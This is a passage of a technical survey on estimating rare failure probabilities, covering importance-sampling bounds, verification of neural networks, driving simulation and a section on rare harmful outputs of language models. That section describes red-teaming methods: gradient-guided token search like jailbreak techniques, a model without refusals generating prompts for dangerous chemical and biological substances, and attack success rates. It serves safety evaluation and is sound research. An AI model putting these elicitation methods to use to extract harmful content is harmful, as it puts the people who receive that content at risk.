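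The warning does improve, because most failures in region A now have a weight of nearly 10, compared with less than 1/22,000 for those in region B. As soon as a failure from region A appears, it dominates the sum and the effective sample size falls to about 1. Until then, the computed error is as misleading as before.

### A bound that holds for any number of runs

Capped weights also make it possible to calculate an upper limit on P that accounts for failures the campaign has not drawn. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, derive one from an empirical Bernstein inequality, which bounds how far an average can stray from its true mean in terms of the measured variance. Let V be the sample variance of the contributions, including the zeros from safe runs. With probability at least 1 − β,

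P ≤ P̂ + √( 2V ln(2/β) / N ) + 7 ln(2/β) / ( 3λ(N − 1) )

The second term relies on the measured variance, which was badly wrong in the example. The last term makes up for that because it depends only on λ, N and β, so it does not shrink when the sample happens to look good.

In the toy system, with λ = 0.1, 509 runs and 95% confidence, the last term is 0.17. The tester who would have reported 3.4 × 10⁻⁶ can now claim only that the system fails on at most 17% of inputs, which is valid but nearly useless. Reducing the last term to 10⁻⁴ takes about 860,000 runs, whereas 30,000 direct runs without a failure would support the same limit. More runs are needed because only the direct runs, a tenth of the total, protect against an unknown region, and because the inequality is nearly three times looser than the exact calculation for zero failures.

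The bound is more useful when failures are common enough for direct sampling to find them. Dietrich and colleagues tested it on sets of starting conditions that a simplified model had classified as safe. In one test, a car had to brake behind another. The simplified model used a braking rate of 8 meters per second squared, but the simulation allowed only 3, and 0.845% of the starting conditions led to a collision. The gap between the bound and this value shrank roughly in proportion to 1/N, compared with 1/√N for the usual bound from direct sampling.

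In the other test, a drone with 12 state variables had to stay within a band of heights, and its failure probability was about 0.0137. With a million runs and β = 10⁻⁶, Dietrich and colleagues obtained a bound of 0.0138, compared with 0.0143 from direct sampling. The learned region did not contain all the failures. The direct draws, 85% of the total, covered the rest because more than one run in a hundred failed. Neither test shows how the method performs when failures are truly rare.

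For rare failures, reporting the known and unknown parts separately is more informative. The tester defines the known region in advance, estimates its probability with a proposal, and uses direct runs to look for failures anywhere else. If 100,000 direct runs contain none, the rest of the failure probability is below 3 × 10⁻⁵ at 95% confidence. For the toy system, the tester would report 3.4 × 10⁻⁶ for region B and an upper bound about nine times as large for everything else. The direct runs would usually find failures in region A as well.

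### An upper bound from safe runs

A tester can get a tighter limit by assuming something about the shape of the failure region. Deep-PrAE, the upper-bound method of Arief and colleagues, assumes that a failing input still fails when its coordinates increase, a property they call orthogonal monotonicity. They state it for inputs with positive coordinates, and a tester can reverse an axis if lower values are more dangerous.

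The toy system satisfies the assumption over the whole plane. If a run at (3.8, 4.3) is safe, then every input with x₁ ≤ 3.8 and x₂ ≤ 4.3 is also safe. The remaining inputs have a total probability of 8.1 × 10⁻⁵, so P cannot be higher than that. This upper bound is 2.3 times the true value and comes from a single safe run. It accounts for region A because every failure lies among the remaining inputs.

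With many safe runs, the proven-safe area is a union of rectangles with a jagged edge, and a proposal that covers the rest needs a component for each of many corners. In the two-input problem, the jagged edge gave 64 dominating points when the true failure region had 2. Arief and colleagues smooth the edge with a neural network:

- they train a classifier on safe and failing runs, which any search or sampling method can supply;
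- they lower its threshold for predicting failure until the area it labels safe lies entirely inside the rectangles;
- they find the dominating points of the area it labels failing and estimate the probability of that area by importance sampling.

The last step doesn't run the system. The tester knows the classifier's area exactly, so an exhaustive search finds every dominating point. A poorly trained classifier makes the limit looser, but the limit remains valid apart from sampling error. Arief and colleagues also derive a lower limit in the same way, from inputs that must fail because they lie beyond a known failure.

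The upper limits can be well above the true failure probability. In a 2022 follow-up, Arief and colleagues tested a simulated car as one vehicle cut in front of it and another followed close behind. The limit was 5.3 times the failure probability measured with a million direct runs. Collecting the training runs in several batches, each near the edge that the previous classifier had learned, reduced the ratio to 2.5 but roughly doubled the computing time. For a traffic-sign classifier with noisy images, batching reduced the ratio from 14.3 to 9.5. Another of their estimates for the cars was only 1% off, but it came from a proposal without the guarantee.

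The upper limit is guaranteed only if the monotonicity assumption holds. Suppose the toy system also failed in a small square of side 0.2 centered on (2, 2). The square's probability of 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ would raise the true failure probability to nearly twice the supposed limit of 8.1 × 10⁻⁵. The safe run at (3.8, 4.3) would not reveal the square.

The assumption is hard to check for a real system. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* includes a test in which one car follows another, and the lead driver changes the throttle at random 15 times in a minute. To support the assumption, the paper plots crashes against pairs of the first five throttle changes, with the others held constant. The crashes look monotone in those plots, but this is weak evidence about 15 inputs that vary together. The assumption is even harder to defend for traffic signs, because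 brightening every pixel of a misread sign could well make it readable.

### Bounds from the network's weights

If the tester can read a neural network's weights, the network's structure can replace an assumption about the shape of the failure region. Mangal and colleagues work backward from the bad outputs to find regions proven to contain every failure, then sample only inside them. These regions are polyhedra, which have flat sides. In their application, they draw pairs of similar inputs at random, and a pair counts as a failure if its outputs differ by more than k times the distance between the inputs. To analyze pairs, they treat two side-by-side copies of the network as one network with twice as many inputs.

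Suppose such an analysis proves that the toy system is safe wherever x₁ < 3.5 and x₂ < 4. The remaining inputs have a probability of 2.6 × 10⁻⁴, and about 13% of them fail. A tester who samples only these inputs, in their operational proportions, needs about 650 runs for a relative error of 10%. This is slightly more than with the well-placed proposals, but the analysis rules out any failure region outside the sampled inputs.

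However, the resulting failure probability is still an estimate, because Mangal and colleagues prove only that the polyhedra contain all the failures and then sample inside them. The total probability of the polyhedra would be a proven upper limit, but it is 7.5 times the true value in this example and could be much looser for a network that is hard to analyze.

*Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) applies branch and bound to neural networks, which can give limits on P without sampling. The basic algorithm divides the input space into boxes and calculates a range that must contain the margin throughout each box. A box is safe if its whole range is positive, and every input in it fails if the whole range is zero or below. The algorithm splits the undecided boxes and repeats. At any time, the total probability of the failing boxes is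 a lower limit on P, and adding the probability of the undecided boxes gives an upper limit. If the algorithm had settled everything in the toy system except a strip 0.1 wide on the safe side of each edge, P would lie between 3.5 × 10⁻⁵ and 5.4 × 10⁻⁵ with certainty.

The main obstacle is network size. As with a grid, the number of boxes can double with every added input. Splitting only where it helps avoids many of these boxes, but many may still remain. Mangal and colleagues did not demonstrate their method on a network of any size. The search for dominating points in a digit classifier with 40 hidden neurons took a week and was only a partial analysis, which suggests how quickly exact reasoning about a network becomes slow.

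These methods also require that the network's output alone determine whether a failure occurs. A misread digit meets this condition, but a collision also depends on the vehicle, the other drivers and the simulator. To apply the same analysis, an engineer would need equations for all of them, including for how the simulator renders any camera images.

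## Rare outputs of language models

Testing a language model often needs no simulator, because the text it produces is usually enough to show whether it has failed. But its inputs are also text, which cannot be changed by arbitrarily small amounts. Most of the methods described so far rely on numbers that can be, such as a sensor error that a tester moves from 3.9 to 4.0. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are about 10⁴⁷ possible sequences of only ten tokens.

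Text also lacks a natural margin. Whether a reply contains working instructions for making a poison is a yes-or-no judgment, and a refusal gives little indication of how close the model came to complying. Splitting and the cross-entropy method both work by tightening a threshold on a score in stages, so the tester has to invent a score before using them.

The operational distribution is the distribution of users' prompts. A developer can draw from it by sampling logged conversations, but cannot compute importance weights because nobody has a formula for the probability of a given prompt.

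Failure rates can matter even when they are extremely small. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that evaluation sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. At a billion queries a day, a failure that occurs once in a billion replies would happen about once a day.

### Failures across prompts and across replies

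Most deployed models sample each token from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can produce a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. Jones and colleagues define the elicitation probability of a prompt x, written e(x) here, as the probability that a reply to x shows a given behavior. The failure probability P is the average of e(x) over users' prompts.

Two models with the same failure probability P can behave very differently. Suppose P is 10⁻⁶ for both. One model always fails on one prompt in a million and never fails on any other. The other has a one-in-a-million chance of failing on each reply, whatever the prompt. Someone who finds the first model's bad prompt can make it fail at will, and the developer can block that prompt. No prompt makes the second model more likely to fail, so a user who tries 1,000 times has about a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure. Testers who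 collect one reply per prompt cannot tell the two models apart, because each fails on average once per million tests.

Some researchers remove the randomness by always taking the model's top-scoring token, a setting known as temperature 0. Then e(x) is either 0 or 1, and only the rate across prompts remains to be estimated. Others fix the prompt and estimate e(x) alone.

### A test with known answers

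In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied how often models fail across prompts, in a setting simple enough to check the estimates. They used transformers, the standard architecture for language models, with one, two and four layers. A model failed when it gave a chosen target token the highest logit, the raw score from which it picks the next token.

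Wu and Hilton built the inputs from eight artificial distributions, such as strings of hexadecimal characters, common English words in random order, and Python tokens beginning with "if". Each token was drawn independently, which made the probability of any input easy to compute. They measured the true probabilities of outputs by running each model on 2³², or about 4.3 billion, random inputs per distribution. For each distribution and model, they selected up to 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, and allowed each method about 65,000 runs of the model. With that many runs, direct sampling would usually never produce the target.

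Two of their methods use importance sampling:

- Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling uses gradients to measure how much each possible token, at each position, raises the target's logit on average. It makes the helpful tokens more likely but still draws every position independently.
- Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling scores the whole input, so it can favor combinations of tokens. Its proposal is proportional to p(x)·exp(M(x)/T), where M(x) is the target's logit and T controls how strongly the proposal favors high values. A Markov chain draws from it by replacing one token at a time. Gradients suggest the replacements, as in a known technique for writing jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training.

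The other two methods run the model on ordinary inputs, record its activations (the numbers it computes internally) or its logits, and extrapolate from these, without searching for an input that produces the target.

Gaussian Logit Difference measures the gap between the highest logit and the target's logit, treats that gap as normally distributed, and calculates the probability that it is zero or less.

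Quadratic Logit Decomposition uses the 512 activations from which the model computes its logits. It transforms them to be uncorrelated with equal variance, then finds the shortest vector that would make the model output the target. This is the design point of the first-order reliability method, applied to activations. Quadratic Logit Decomposition then splits the activation vector recorded for each input into a part along the direction of this shortest vector and a remainder, and pairs every part with every remainder. From 65,536 inputs it gets 4.3 billion synthetic activation vectors, and the estimate is the fraction of these that would produce the target.

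The pairing helps only if both parts contribute to the failure. If a system with two standard normal inputs fails when (x₁ + x₂)/√2 ≥ 4, its failure probability is 3.17 × 10⁻⁵, and 180 draws give 32,400 pairs, enough to expect about one failure. Region A of the toy system has the same probability, but whether an input is in it depends only on x₁, so pairing the x₁ values with other x₂ values adds no information. The pairing also assumes that the two parts are independent, but rescaling only makes them uncorrelated.

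### How Wu and Hilton scored the estimates

An ordinary squared error would hardly register the difference between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁹. Wu and Hilton therefore used the Itakura–Saito loss, which depends only on the ratio of the true probability P to the estimate P̂:

loss = P/P̂ − ln(P/P̂) − 1

The loss is zero for a perfect estimate, 1.4 for one that is ten times too high and 6.7 for one that is ten times too low. It is infinite for an estimate of zero, which several methods often returned. Wu and Hilton therefore transformed every estimate P̂ to a·P̂ᶜ + b, choosing a, b and c separately for each method and distribution to minimize the loss. They scored each token using values of a, b and c fitted to the other tokens.

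| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess (stands for direct sampling) | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Gaussian Logit Difference | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Quadratic Logit Decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Independent Token Gradient | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Metropolis–Hastings | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did best at every model size. Its independent version was better on the smallest model and its Metropolis–Hastings version on the other two, probably because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens. None of the methods was precise, even after the fit. A loss of 1.48 corresponds to an estimate about 11 times too high or 3.8 times too low.

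Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation because importance sampling has to find failing inputs, which is sometimes infeasible. For example, if a model outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, nobody knows how to find an input that produces a particular hash, but treating the output as random gives an estimate of that hash's probability. Their own extrapolation method, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, improved when they gave it many more samples but then leveled off, still behind importance sampling, so its independence assumption was the limiting factor.

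### A score that accepts zero

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object to the fitting step. Choosing a, b and c requires the true probabilities, which nobody has for a deployed model. The constant b also replaces every estimate of zero with a sensible small number, so the published scores describe estimates that a tester could not have produced.

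Their alternative, the Shifted-Power Bregman loss, scores the raw estimates:

loss = ∫ (t − P)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, with t running from P to P̂

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. The exponent α sets how heavily the loss penalizes underestimates relative to overestimates. With ε = 0, α = 2 gives the Itakura–Saito loss, and α = 1.5 makes overestimating and underestimating by the same factor equally bad. Parulekar and Liu multiply each token's loss by P^(α−2), so that a tenfold error counts about the same at a probability of 10⁻⁵ as at 10⁻⁹. An optional factor gives more weight to the rarest events.

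At α = 1.5, the penalty for a tenfold error in either direction is about 3. With the paper's value of ε, the penalty for estimating zero when the true probability is 10⁻⁷ is about 330, and a value of ε 100 times as large would reduce it to about 30. A large penalty for zero estimates is defensible, since reporting that a failure never happens is a serious error, but its size is a choice that strongly affects the scores of methods that often return zero.

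### Splitting among activations

Parulekar and Liu also propose an estimator that applies multilevel splitting to activations instead of text. An activation vector has a natural margin, which is the highest logit among the other tokens minus the target token's logit. Unlike a sentence, it can also change by small amounts.

The Markov chain requires a measure of how typical a set of activations is, and no formula for that exists. Parulekar and Liu assume that each of the 512 rescaled activations independently follows a Student-t distribution, which resembles a normal distribution but produces extreme values more often. Each step of the chain adds noise and moves the sample along the gradient of this assumed density, toward more typical activations. The gradient only keeps the samples plausible, and the splitting thresholds move them toward the target. Parulekar and Liu used 2,000 samples and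 900 steps per round.

The table shows how the ranking on the four-layer model changes with the scoring. Lower is better, and numbers are comparable only within a column.

| Method | Wu and Hilton's fitted score | New loss, errors equal in both directions (α = 1.5) | New loss, underestimates worse (α = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolis–Hastings | 1.48 | 380 | 279,000 |
| Independent Token Gradient | 1.92 | 707 | 538,000 |
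| Quadratic Logit Decomposition | 2.16 | 47 | 857 |
| Splitting among activations | not tested | 28 | 4,547 |

The importance samplers rank last instead of first because they often return zero for the rarest tokens. Splitting is best when overestimates and underestimates count equally, by a wide margin on the one-layer model (17 against 67) and a narrow one on the two-layer model (51 against 54). When underestimates count more, Quadratic Logit Decomposition is best at every model size because it tends to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu also fixed a bug in that method's public code, which improved its results.

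The reference probabilities for rare tokens are uncertain too. An event of probability 10⁻⁹ should appear only about four times in 2³² inputs, so its reference probability has a relative error of 48%. When Parulekar and Liu left out the tokens with the least reliable references, splitting no longer beat Quadratic Logit Decomposition at every size. Splitting's advantage was largest for the rarest events.

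Splitting also depends on the assumed distribution of activations. In a check on 12 tokens with hexadecimal inputs, a Student-t distribution with the chosen setting gave estimates at least 1,000 times too low for 8% of tokens, and a normal distribution did so for 92%. The chains mixed well, so longer runs would probably not have helped. Agreement between repeated runs is weak evidence of accuracy here too, because the typical spread between runs for one token was at most 0.1 orders of magnitude, while the errors varied across tokens by 0.7 to 3.1 orders of magnitude.

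Splitting takes 300 to 400 times as long per token as Quadratic Logit Decomposition, and some of the activations it reaches may not correspond to any actual text. Both methods need only a sample of inputs and no formula for the inputs' probability, which would be an advantage with users' prompts. But neither Wu and Hilton nor Parulekar and Liu tested this, and all their results concern single tokens from very small models.

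### Forecasting from the most dangerous prompts in a test

Jones and colleagues worked with full-sized commercial models. They measured e(x) for a modest number of prompts and extrapolated to the prompts that a much larger deployment would include, rather than trying to sample the rare failures.

Jones and colleagues give each prompt x the score ψ = −ln(−ln e(x)), which rises with the elicitation probability e(x). Extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in big samples, suggests that for high scores the logarithm of the fraction of prompts scoring above ψ is approximately linear in ψ. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. Under this fit, −ln e(x) for the highest-scoring prompt out of n shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold.

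For example, suppose one test prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ or more, and one in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴ or more. The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4, and the line predicts that it shrinks by another third each time prompts become ten times rarer. This gives an exponent of 2.67 for the top prompt in 10,000 and 1.78 for the top prompt in 100,000, or an elicitation probability of about 1.7%. Averaging over the whole fitted tail gives a failure probability P of about 1.3 × 10⁻⁶. More than 90% of P comes from prompts rarer than one in 1,000, so a test of 1,000 prompts would directly measure almost none of it.

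Jones and colleagues use the fitted tail to forecast three quantities: the highest elicitation probability among n prompts, the fraction of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold, and the chance that at least one of n replies shows the behavior.

To check the forecasts, the researchers had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without safety refusals write 100,000 prompts asking how to make each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They fitted the forecasts on a test set of 100 to 1,000 prompts and checked them on a separate deployment set of 10,000 to 90,000. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models from which Anthropic trained them. In most experiments, e(x) was the probability of one particular harmful sentence or keyword, which can be computed directly from the model's token probabilities. Sampling whole replies would be closer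 to the real risk but requires far more computation.

Forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were within a factor of ten of the outcome 72% of the time. Jones and colleagues report 86% for their misuse forecasts, which used 900 prompts for fitting and 90,000 for checking. They describe their forecasts as accurate across up to three orders of magnitude in the number of queries. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a normal distribution to all the scores.

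The average error was less reassuring, at 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of 50), compared with 2.4 for the simpler method. If this average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

A likely cause is that ten scores from one test set determine the whole line. The method also assumes that the rarest prompts continue the pattern of the less rare ones. Suppose one prompt in 50,000 uses a trick unlike anything else and nearly always succeeds. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 98% chance of not containing it, and the line would not predict it. The first-order method makes a similar assumption about the shape of a failure region, based on only one point.

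### A modified model as the proposal

For a fixed prompt, the density that importance sampling needs is available, because a language model gives the probability of every token it generates. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, use this to estimate e(x) when it is very small. They modify a copy of the model so that it produces the failure often, and draw replies from the copy. The importance weight of a reply is a product over its tokens, where p is the original model and q is the copy:

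w(y) = ∏ₗ p(yₗ | earlier tokens) / q(yₗ | earlier tokens)

Small differences in token probability multiply over a long reply, as they do over other long inputs. If the copy gives each of 50 tokens 90% of the probability the original model gives it, the reply's weight is 0.9⁻⁵⁰, or about 194.

Yang and colleagues split the error into two sources. With N replies, a share r of which fail, the squared relative error is

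( (1 − r) + D ) / (r N)

where D measures how much the copy distorts the proportions among failing replies. It is zero if every failing reply has become more likely by the same factor. With r = 0.5 and no distortion, 100 replies give a relative error of 10%.

Distortion usually means that the copy gives too little probability to some of the ways to fail, which Yang and colleagues call under-coverage. Suppose that the original model can fail in two equally likely ways, and that the copy fails half the time but in one of these ways only once per 1,000 failures. D is then about 249, and reducing the error to 10% takes about 50,000 replies. With 128 replies, a tester would usually miss the rarely sampled way to fail and report about half the true value, the same kind of error that comes from missing a failure region. Yang and colleagues therefore use the effective sample size only to adjust the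 copy's training, not to certify coverage.

They also deal with the missing margin by separating the definition of failure from the signal that guides the search. For an agent that gains elevated permissions and then deletes a database, the signal could be the probability of issuing a delete command. The signal can include many harmless cases because the estimate counts only real failures. But if it leaves out some ways to fail, the copy is likely to miss them.

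The tests used GPT-2 Small, with about 120 million parameters, and a Google Gemma-2 model with about 2.6 billion. They covered more than 300 events with probabilities as low as 10⁻⁹. Most were the appearance of a chosen token anywhere in a reply of up to 50 tokens. Their probabilities are easy to check, because adding up the token's probability at each position until it first appears gives an unbiased estimate from every ordinary reply. The reference value for the rarest GPT-2 event had an error of 0.74%.

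For events with probabilities between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹, Yang and colleagues report an average efficiency gain of more than 800 times over direct sampling, including the computation for training the copy. On GPT-2, estimating the probability of an event rarer than 10⁻⁷ took 128 replies after training. The 95th-percentile error of repeated estimates averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 16. These estimates are rough, but direct sampling with 128 replies would almost always give an estimate of zero. Yang and colleagues also report that a Markov chain method from earlier in 2026 found no failures for events rarer than about 10⁻⁵.

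They computed the final estimates from fresh replies, so the training does not bias them. However, the appearance of a word is an ideal signal for guiding the search, unlike a harmful plan that unfolds over many steps. Each estimate also covers only one prompt, so estimating P would require repeating the procedure over a sample of users' prompts or training one copy that works for all of them.

### Attack success rates

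The figure developers most often have from red-teaming, the search for inputs that make a model misbehave, is the attack success rate. This is the share of attacks by testers or automated attackers that succeeded. It depends on the attackers' skill and persistence, and on how many attempts count as one attack. If a prompt has a 1% chance of eliciting misbehavior each time it is sent, an attacker who sends it 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

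Estimating a deployment failure rate from attack results requires at least two more numbers: the share of real prompts that resemble the attacks, and the failure rate on all other prompts. Suppose that attacks succeed 20% of the time and make up one user prompt in 100,000. They contribute 2 × 10⁻⁶ to P. If the model also fails on one ordinary prompt in 100,000, ordinary use contributes about five times as much, 10⁻⁵, and the red team's results include none of those failures. Halving the attack success rate would then reduce P by less than a tenth.

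Wu and Hilton point out that any red-teaming method can become an importance sampler if the tester can compute the weights, which requires the probability of each attack prompt under both the attacker's distribution and the users'. The tester can compute the first probability if the attacker is a language model, but not if it is a human red team, and there is no formula for the second in either case. Jones and colleagues avoid the weights by assuming that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. Since a model wrote their prompts to elicit dangerous instructions, their forecasts apply to large numbers of similar attacks, not to ordinary traffic. They suggest that data from a beta test would partly close this gap, though users' behavior may change afterward.

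Sampling real traffic directly avoids the problem of weights but requires a very accurate judge. Suppose a model fails once in a million replies and an automated judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000. Among a million random replies, the judge would flag about 1,000 harmless ones and perhaps one real failure. People would have to read all the flagged replies to estimate the failure rate, and an estimate based on one failure would have a relative error of about 100%. Finding no failures in 30,000 tests supports an upper limit of 10⁻⁴ on the failure rate, which would still allow up to 100,000 failures a day at a billion replies a day.

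## The probability model of operation and the simulator

A failure rate measured in simulation depends on the system, the operational distribution p(x), and the simulator that determines which inputs fail. People have to build the last two, and both contain errors. The sampling methods described so far take them as given, so their standard errors reflect only the limited number of tests. If p(x) is wrong, the estimated failure rate can have a small standard error and still be wrong.

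### Building the operational distribution

Aviation has decades of experience with this problem. The review *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) describes encounter models, which give the probabilities of the different ways two aircraft can fly close to each other. For the models behind ACAS X, analysts searched nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States for encounters. They then fitted two Bayesian networks, which represent a joint distribution through the dependencies between variables. One network generates the starting state of an encounter, and the other generates each time step from the one before. The dependencies matter because, for example, aircraft fly faster at higher altitudes, so a model that drew speed and altitude independently would produce encounters that never happen.

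New types of aircraft have no records of past operation, so analysts rely on expert knowledge. Often an expert chooses a probability distribution with a convenient formula. Arief and colleagues, for example, assume a normal distribution and use its formula in their search for dominating points.

For road traffic, O'Kelly and colleagues learned part of the distribution from NGSim, a public set of highway traffic videos from the US Department of Transportation, by training neural networks to drive like the recorded people. Training a network only to predict a driver's next action works poorly, because small mistakes lead it into situations that the recordings don't contain. The researchers therefore trained two networks against each other. One drives in simulation, and the other tries to distinguish its driving from the recordings. The driving network earns more reward when its driving is harder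 to distinguish.

A single network would represent only one style of driving, so they trained an ensemble and fitted a normal distribution to the 404 weights in the networks' last layer. There were fewer networks than weights, too few to determine how all the weights vary together, so they used a method that assumes most pairs of weights have no direct dependence. The spread of the fitted distribution measures how much the trained networks differ, which is not necessarily how much drivers differ.

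O'Kelly and colleagues set the starting conditions by hand. Each car starts within a 40-meter stretch of road, no more than 25 centimeters from the center of its lane, at a speed between 10 and 20 meters per second. Anything outside these ranges has probability zero, so no simulated car ever starts at 25 meters per second. The recordings show people driving among other people, and O'Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that the recordings contain no information about how people react to an automated vehicle.

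They state that the failure rate is meaningful only if the distribution can be estimated. Their search still finds dangerous scenarios when the distribution is somewhat wrong, so it remains useful for debugging even if the rate is unreliable.

### Why data are thinnest where failures lie

Liu and Feng (2022) point out in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* that most recorded data contain little information about rare events. If other drivers have a one-in-a-million probability of doing something dangerous, a behavior model whose probabilities are off by one in a thousand may look very accurate in ordinary traffic and still produce the dangerous behavior a thousand times too often.

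Even the largest study of everyday driving contains little data on crashes. It continuously recorded 34.5 million miles, according to *Integrated Scenario-based Analysis* (2024). *Harnessing Ambient Sensing & Naturalistic Driving Systems* (2020), an analysis of school zones, drew on 1,877 crashes and 6,881 near-crashes from the same study. That is roughly one crash per 18,000 miles, spread across many kinds of road, weather and maneuver. At the American fatality rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, 34.5 million miles would be expected to include 0.4 deaths.

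A tester with few extreme records has to assume the shape of the tail. Suppose x₁ in the toy system follows a Student-t distribution with 10 degrees of freedom, rescaled to have the same mean and standard deviation as the standard normal. Among 1,000 recorded values, about 3.7 would exceed 3, compared with 1.35 for the normal distribution, a small difference to detect. More than half of data sets of this size would contain no value above 4. Yet the probability of region A would be 6.0 × 10⁻⁴, about 19 times as high as under the normal distribution.

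*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which over 90% of crashes involving automated vehicles happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behavior beforehand. To account for such crashes, the probability model has to get common situations and their combinations right, as well as extreme ones.

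### How errors in the distribution carry over

Small errors in p(x) become large errors in the failure rate because failures lie in the tail of p(x). The table shows the probability of region A, where x₁ ≥ 4, under several versions of the distribution of x₁.

| Distribution of x₁ | Probability of region A | Compared with the standard normal |
|---|---|---|
| Standard normal | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 |
| Mean higher by 0.5 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 7.3 times |
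| Mean lower by 0.5 | 3.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.11 times |
| Standard deviation higher by 10% | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.4 times |
| Student-t, same mean and standard deviation | 6.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 19 times |

The failure rate therefore rises about sevenfold if a sensor's average error drifts by half its usual spread. The 451 runs that measure region A to within 10% would not show this increase.

Near the standard normal distribution, an error of 0.01 in the mean changes the probability of region A by about 4%, and an error of 1% in the standard deviation changes it by about 17%. To keep the combined effect to about 10%, the tester needs around 16,000 recorded values of x₁. Estimating the probability by counting values above 4 would take 3.2 million. The smaller sample is enough only because the tester assumes a normal distribution. If the tail has a different shape, more data on ordinary values won't correct the result.

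### Bounding the effect of a wrong distribution

Let p′(x) be the true operational distribution and P′ the failure probability under it. A common measure of the difference between p and p′ is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that they assign to the same event. If this distance is at most 0.01, then

P′ ≤ P + 0.01

A traffic model can give every event a probability within 0.01 of the true one and still be too inaccurate to estimate the rate of a rare failure. If it puts the failure's probability at P = 10⁻⁵, the true rate could be anywhere from zero to about one in a hundred.

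The distance is more useful for comparing kinds of crash. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) uses it to compare the mix of crash types from its generator, CrashSim, with the mix in real crash data. A close match shows that the generated crashes are of realistic kinds, but not that the generator produces them at the right rate.

A limit on the density ratio is much more informative. If p′(x) ≤ Λ p(x) for every failing input x, then

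P′ = ∫ 1{g(x) ≤ 0} p′(x) dx ≤ Λ ∫ 1{g(x) ≤ 0} p(x) dx = ΛP

The bound scales with P, so it remains useful however rare the failure is. Λ only has to bound the ratio over the failure regions, but data are thinnest there, so the tester usually has to justify Λ by argument instead of measuring it. This can be done when only the mix of known conditions changes. Suppose 10% of the simulated runs take place at night, 30% of real operation does, and the model is right about nights and days separately. Then the ratio is at most 3, so the real failure rate is at most three times the simulated one.

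When the mean of x₁ shifts by 0.5, the ratio is exp(0.5x₁ − 0.125), which has no upper limit. The tester can use its maximum for x₁ ≤ 6, which is 17.7, and add the probability of x₁ > 6 under p′, about 2 × 10⁻⁸. The resulting bound on the probability of region A under p′ is 5.6 × 10⁻⁴, about 2.4 times the true value.

### Reweighting stored runs

When the estimate of p(x) changes, the tester doesn't necessarily have to run the simulator again. If the stored runs came from a proposal q(x), the new estimate is

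P̂′ = (1/N) Σᵢ 1{g(x⁽ⁱ⁾) ≤ 0} · p′(x⁽ⁱ⁾)/q(x⁽ⁱ⁾)

When p(x) changes, only the weights change, because whether an input fails depends on the system and the simulator. The 451 runs from the proposal centered at (4, 0) give region A's probability after the shift of 0.5 with a relative error of about 9%. Recalculating the estimate for every plausible version of p(x) takes almost no computation and shows how sensitive the estimate is to p(x).

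Reweighting fails when the new distribution makes inputs common that the proposal rarely produced. Suppose the mean of x₂ rises by 1 instead. Region B's probability rises from 3.4 × 10⁻⁶ to 2.3 × 10⁻⁴, but there is only a 0.15% chance that any of the 451 stored runs lies in region B. The tester would typically report a failure probability of about 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ with a relative error of 18%. The true value is eight times higher because region B, which contributed only a tenth of the failure probability under the old distribution, contributes most of it under the new one.

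Small shifts in many inputs also increase the number of stored runs needed. If 120 further inputs that have no effect on failure each shift by 0.2, measuring region A to within 10% takes about 67,000 stored runs instead of 451.

Mixing in direct samples, as Dietrich and colleagues do, offers some protection. If a tenth of the stored runs came from the old operational distribution, the old weights are at most 10 and the new weights of failing runs are at most 10Λ. If Λ is infinite, the new weights may be unbounded. Reweighting is also impossible for inputs the old model excluded, such as O'Kelly's cars at 25 meters per second.

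The definition of the input x also affects whether stored runs remain usable when the driver model changes. Liu and colleagues define x as the starting state followed by the surrounding vehicles' actions at every time step. A new driver model can assign a probability to each stored action, so the runs can be reused. In O'Kelly's model, x contains network weights, which have no meaning in a network of a different design.

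### From simulated failures to real ones

Now suppose that p(x) is exactly right. An input can still pass in simulation and fail in reality, which is a miss, or fail in simulation and pass in reality, which is a false alarm. Every real failure either also fails in simulation or is a miss, so

P_real = P(fails in both) + P_miss ≤ P_sim + P_miss

The inequality holds because every input that fails in both also fails in simulation. More simulated runs make P_sim more precise but do not change P_miss. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) likewise distinguishes sampling uncertainty, which repetition reduces, from systematic modeling error, which it does not.

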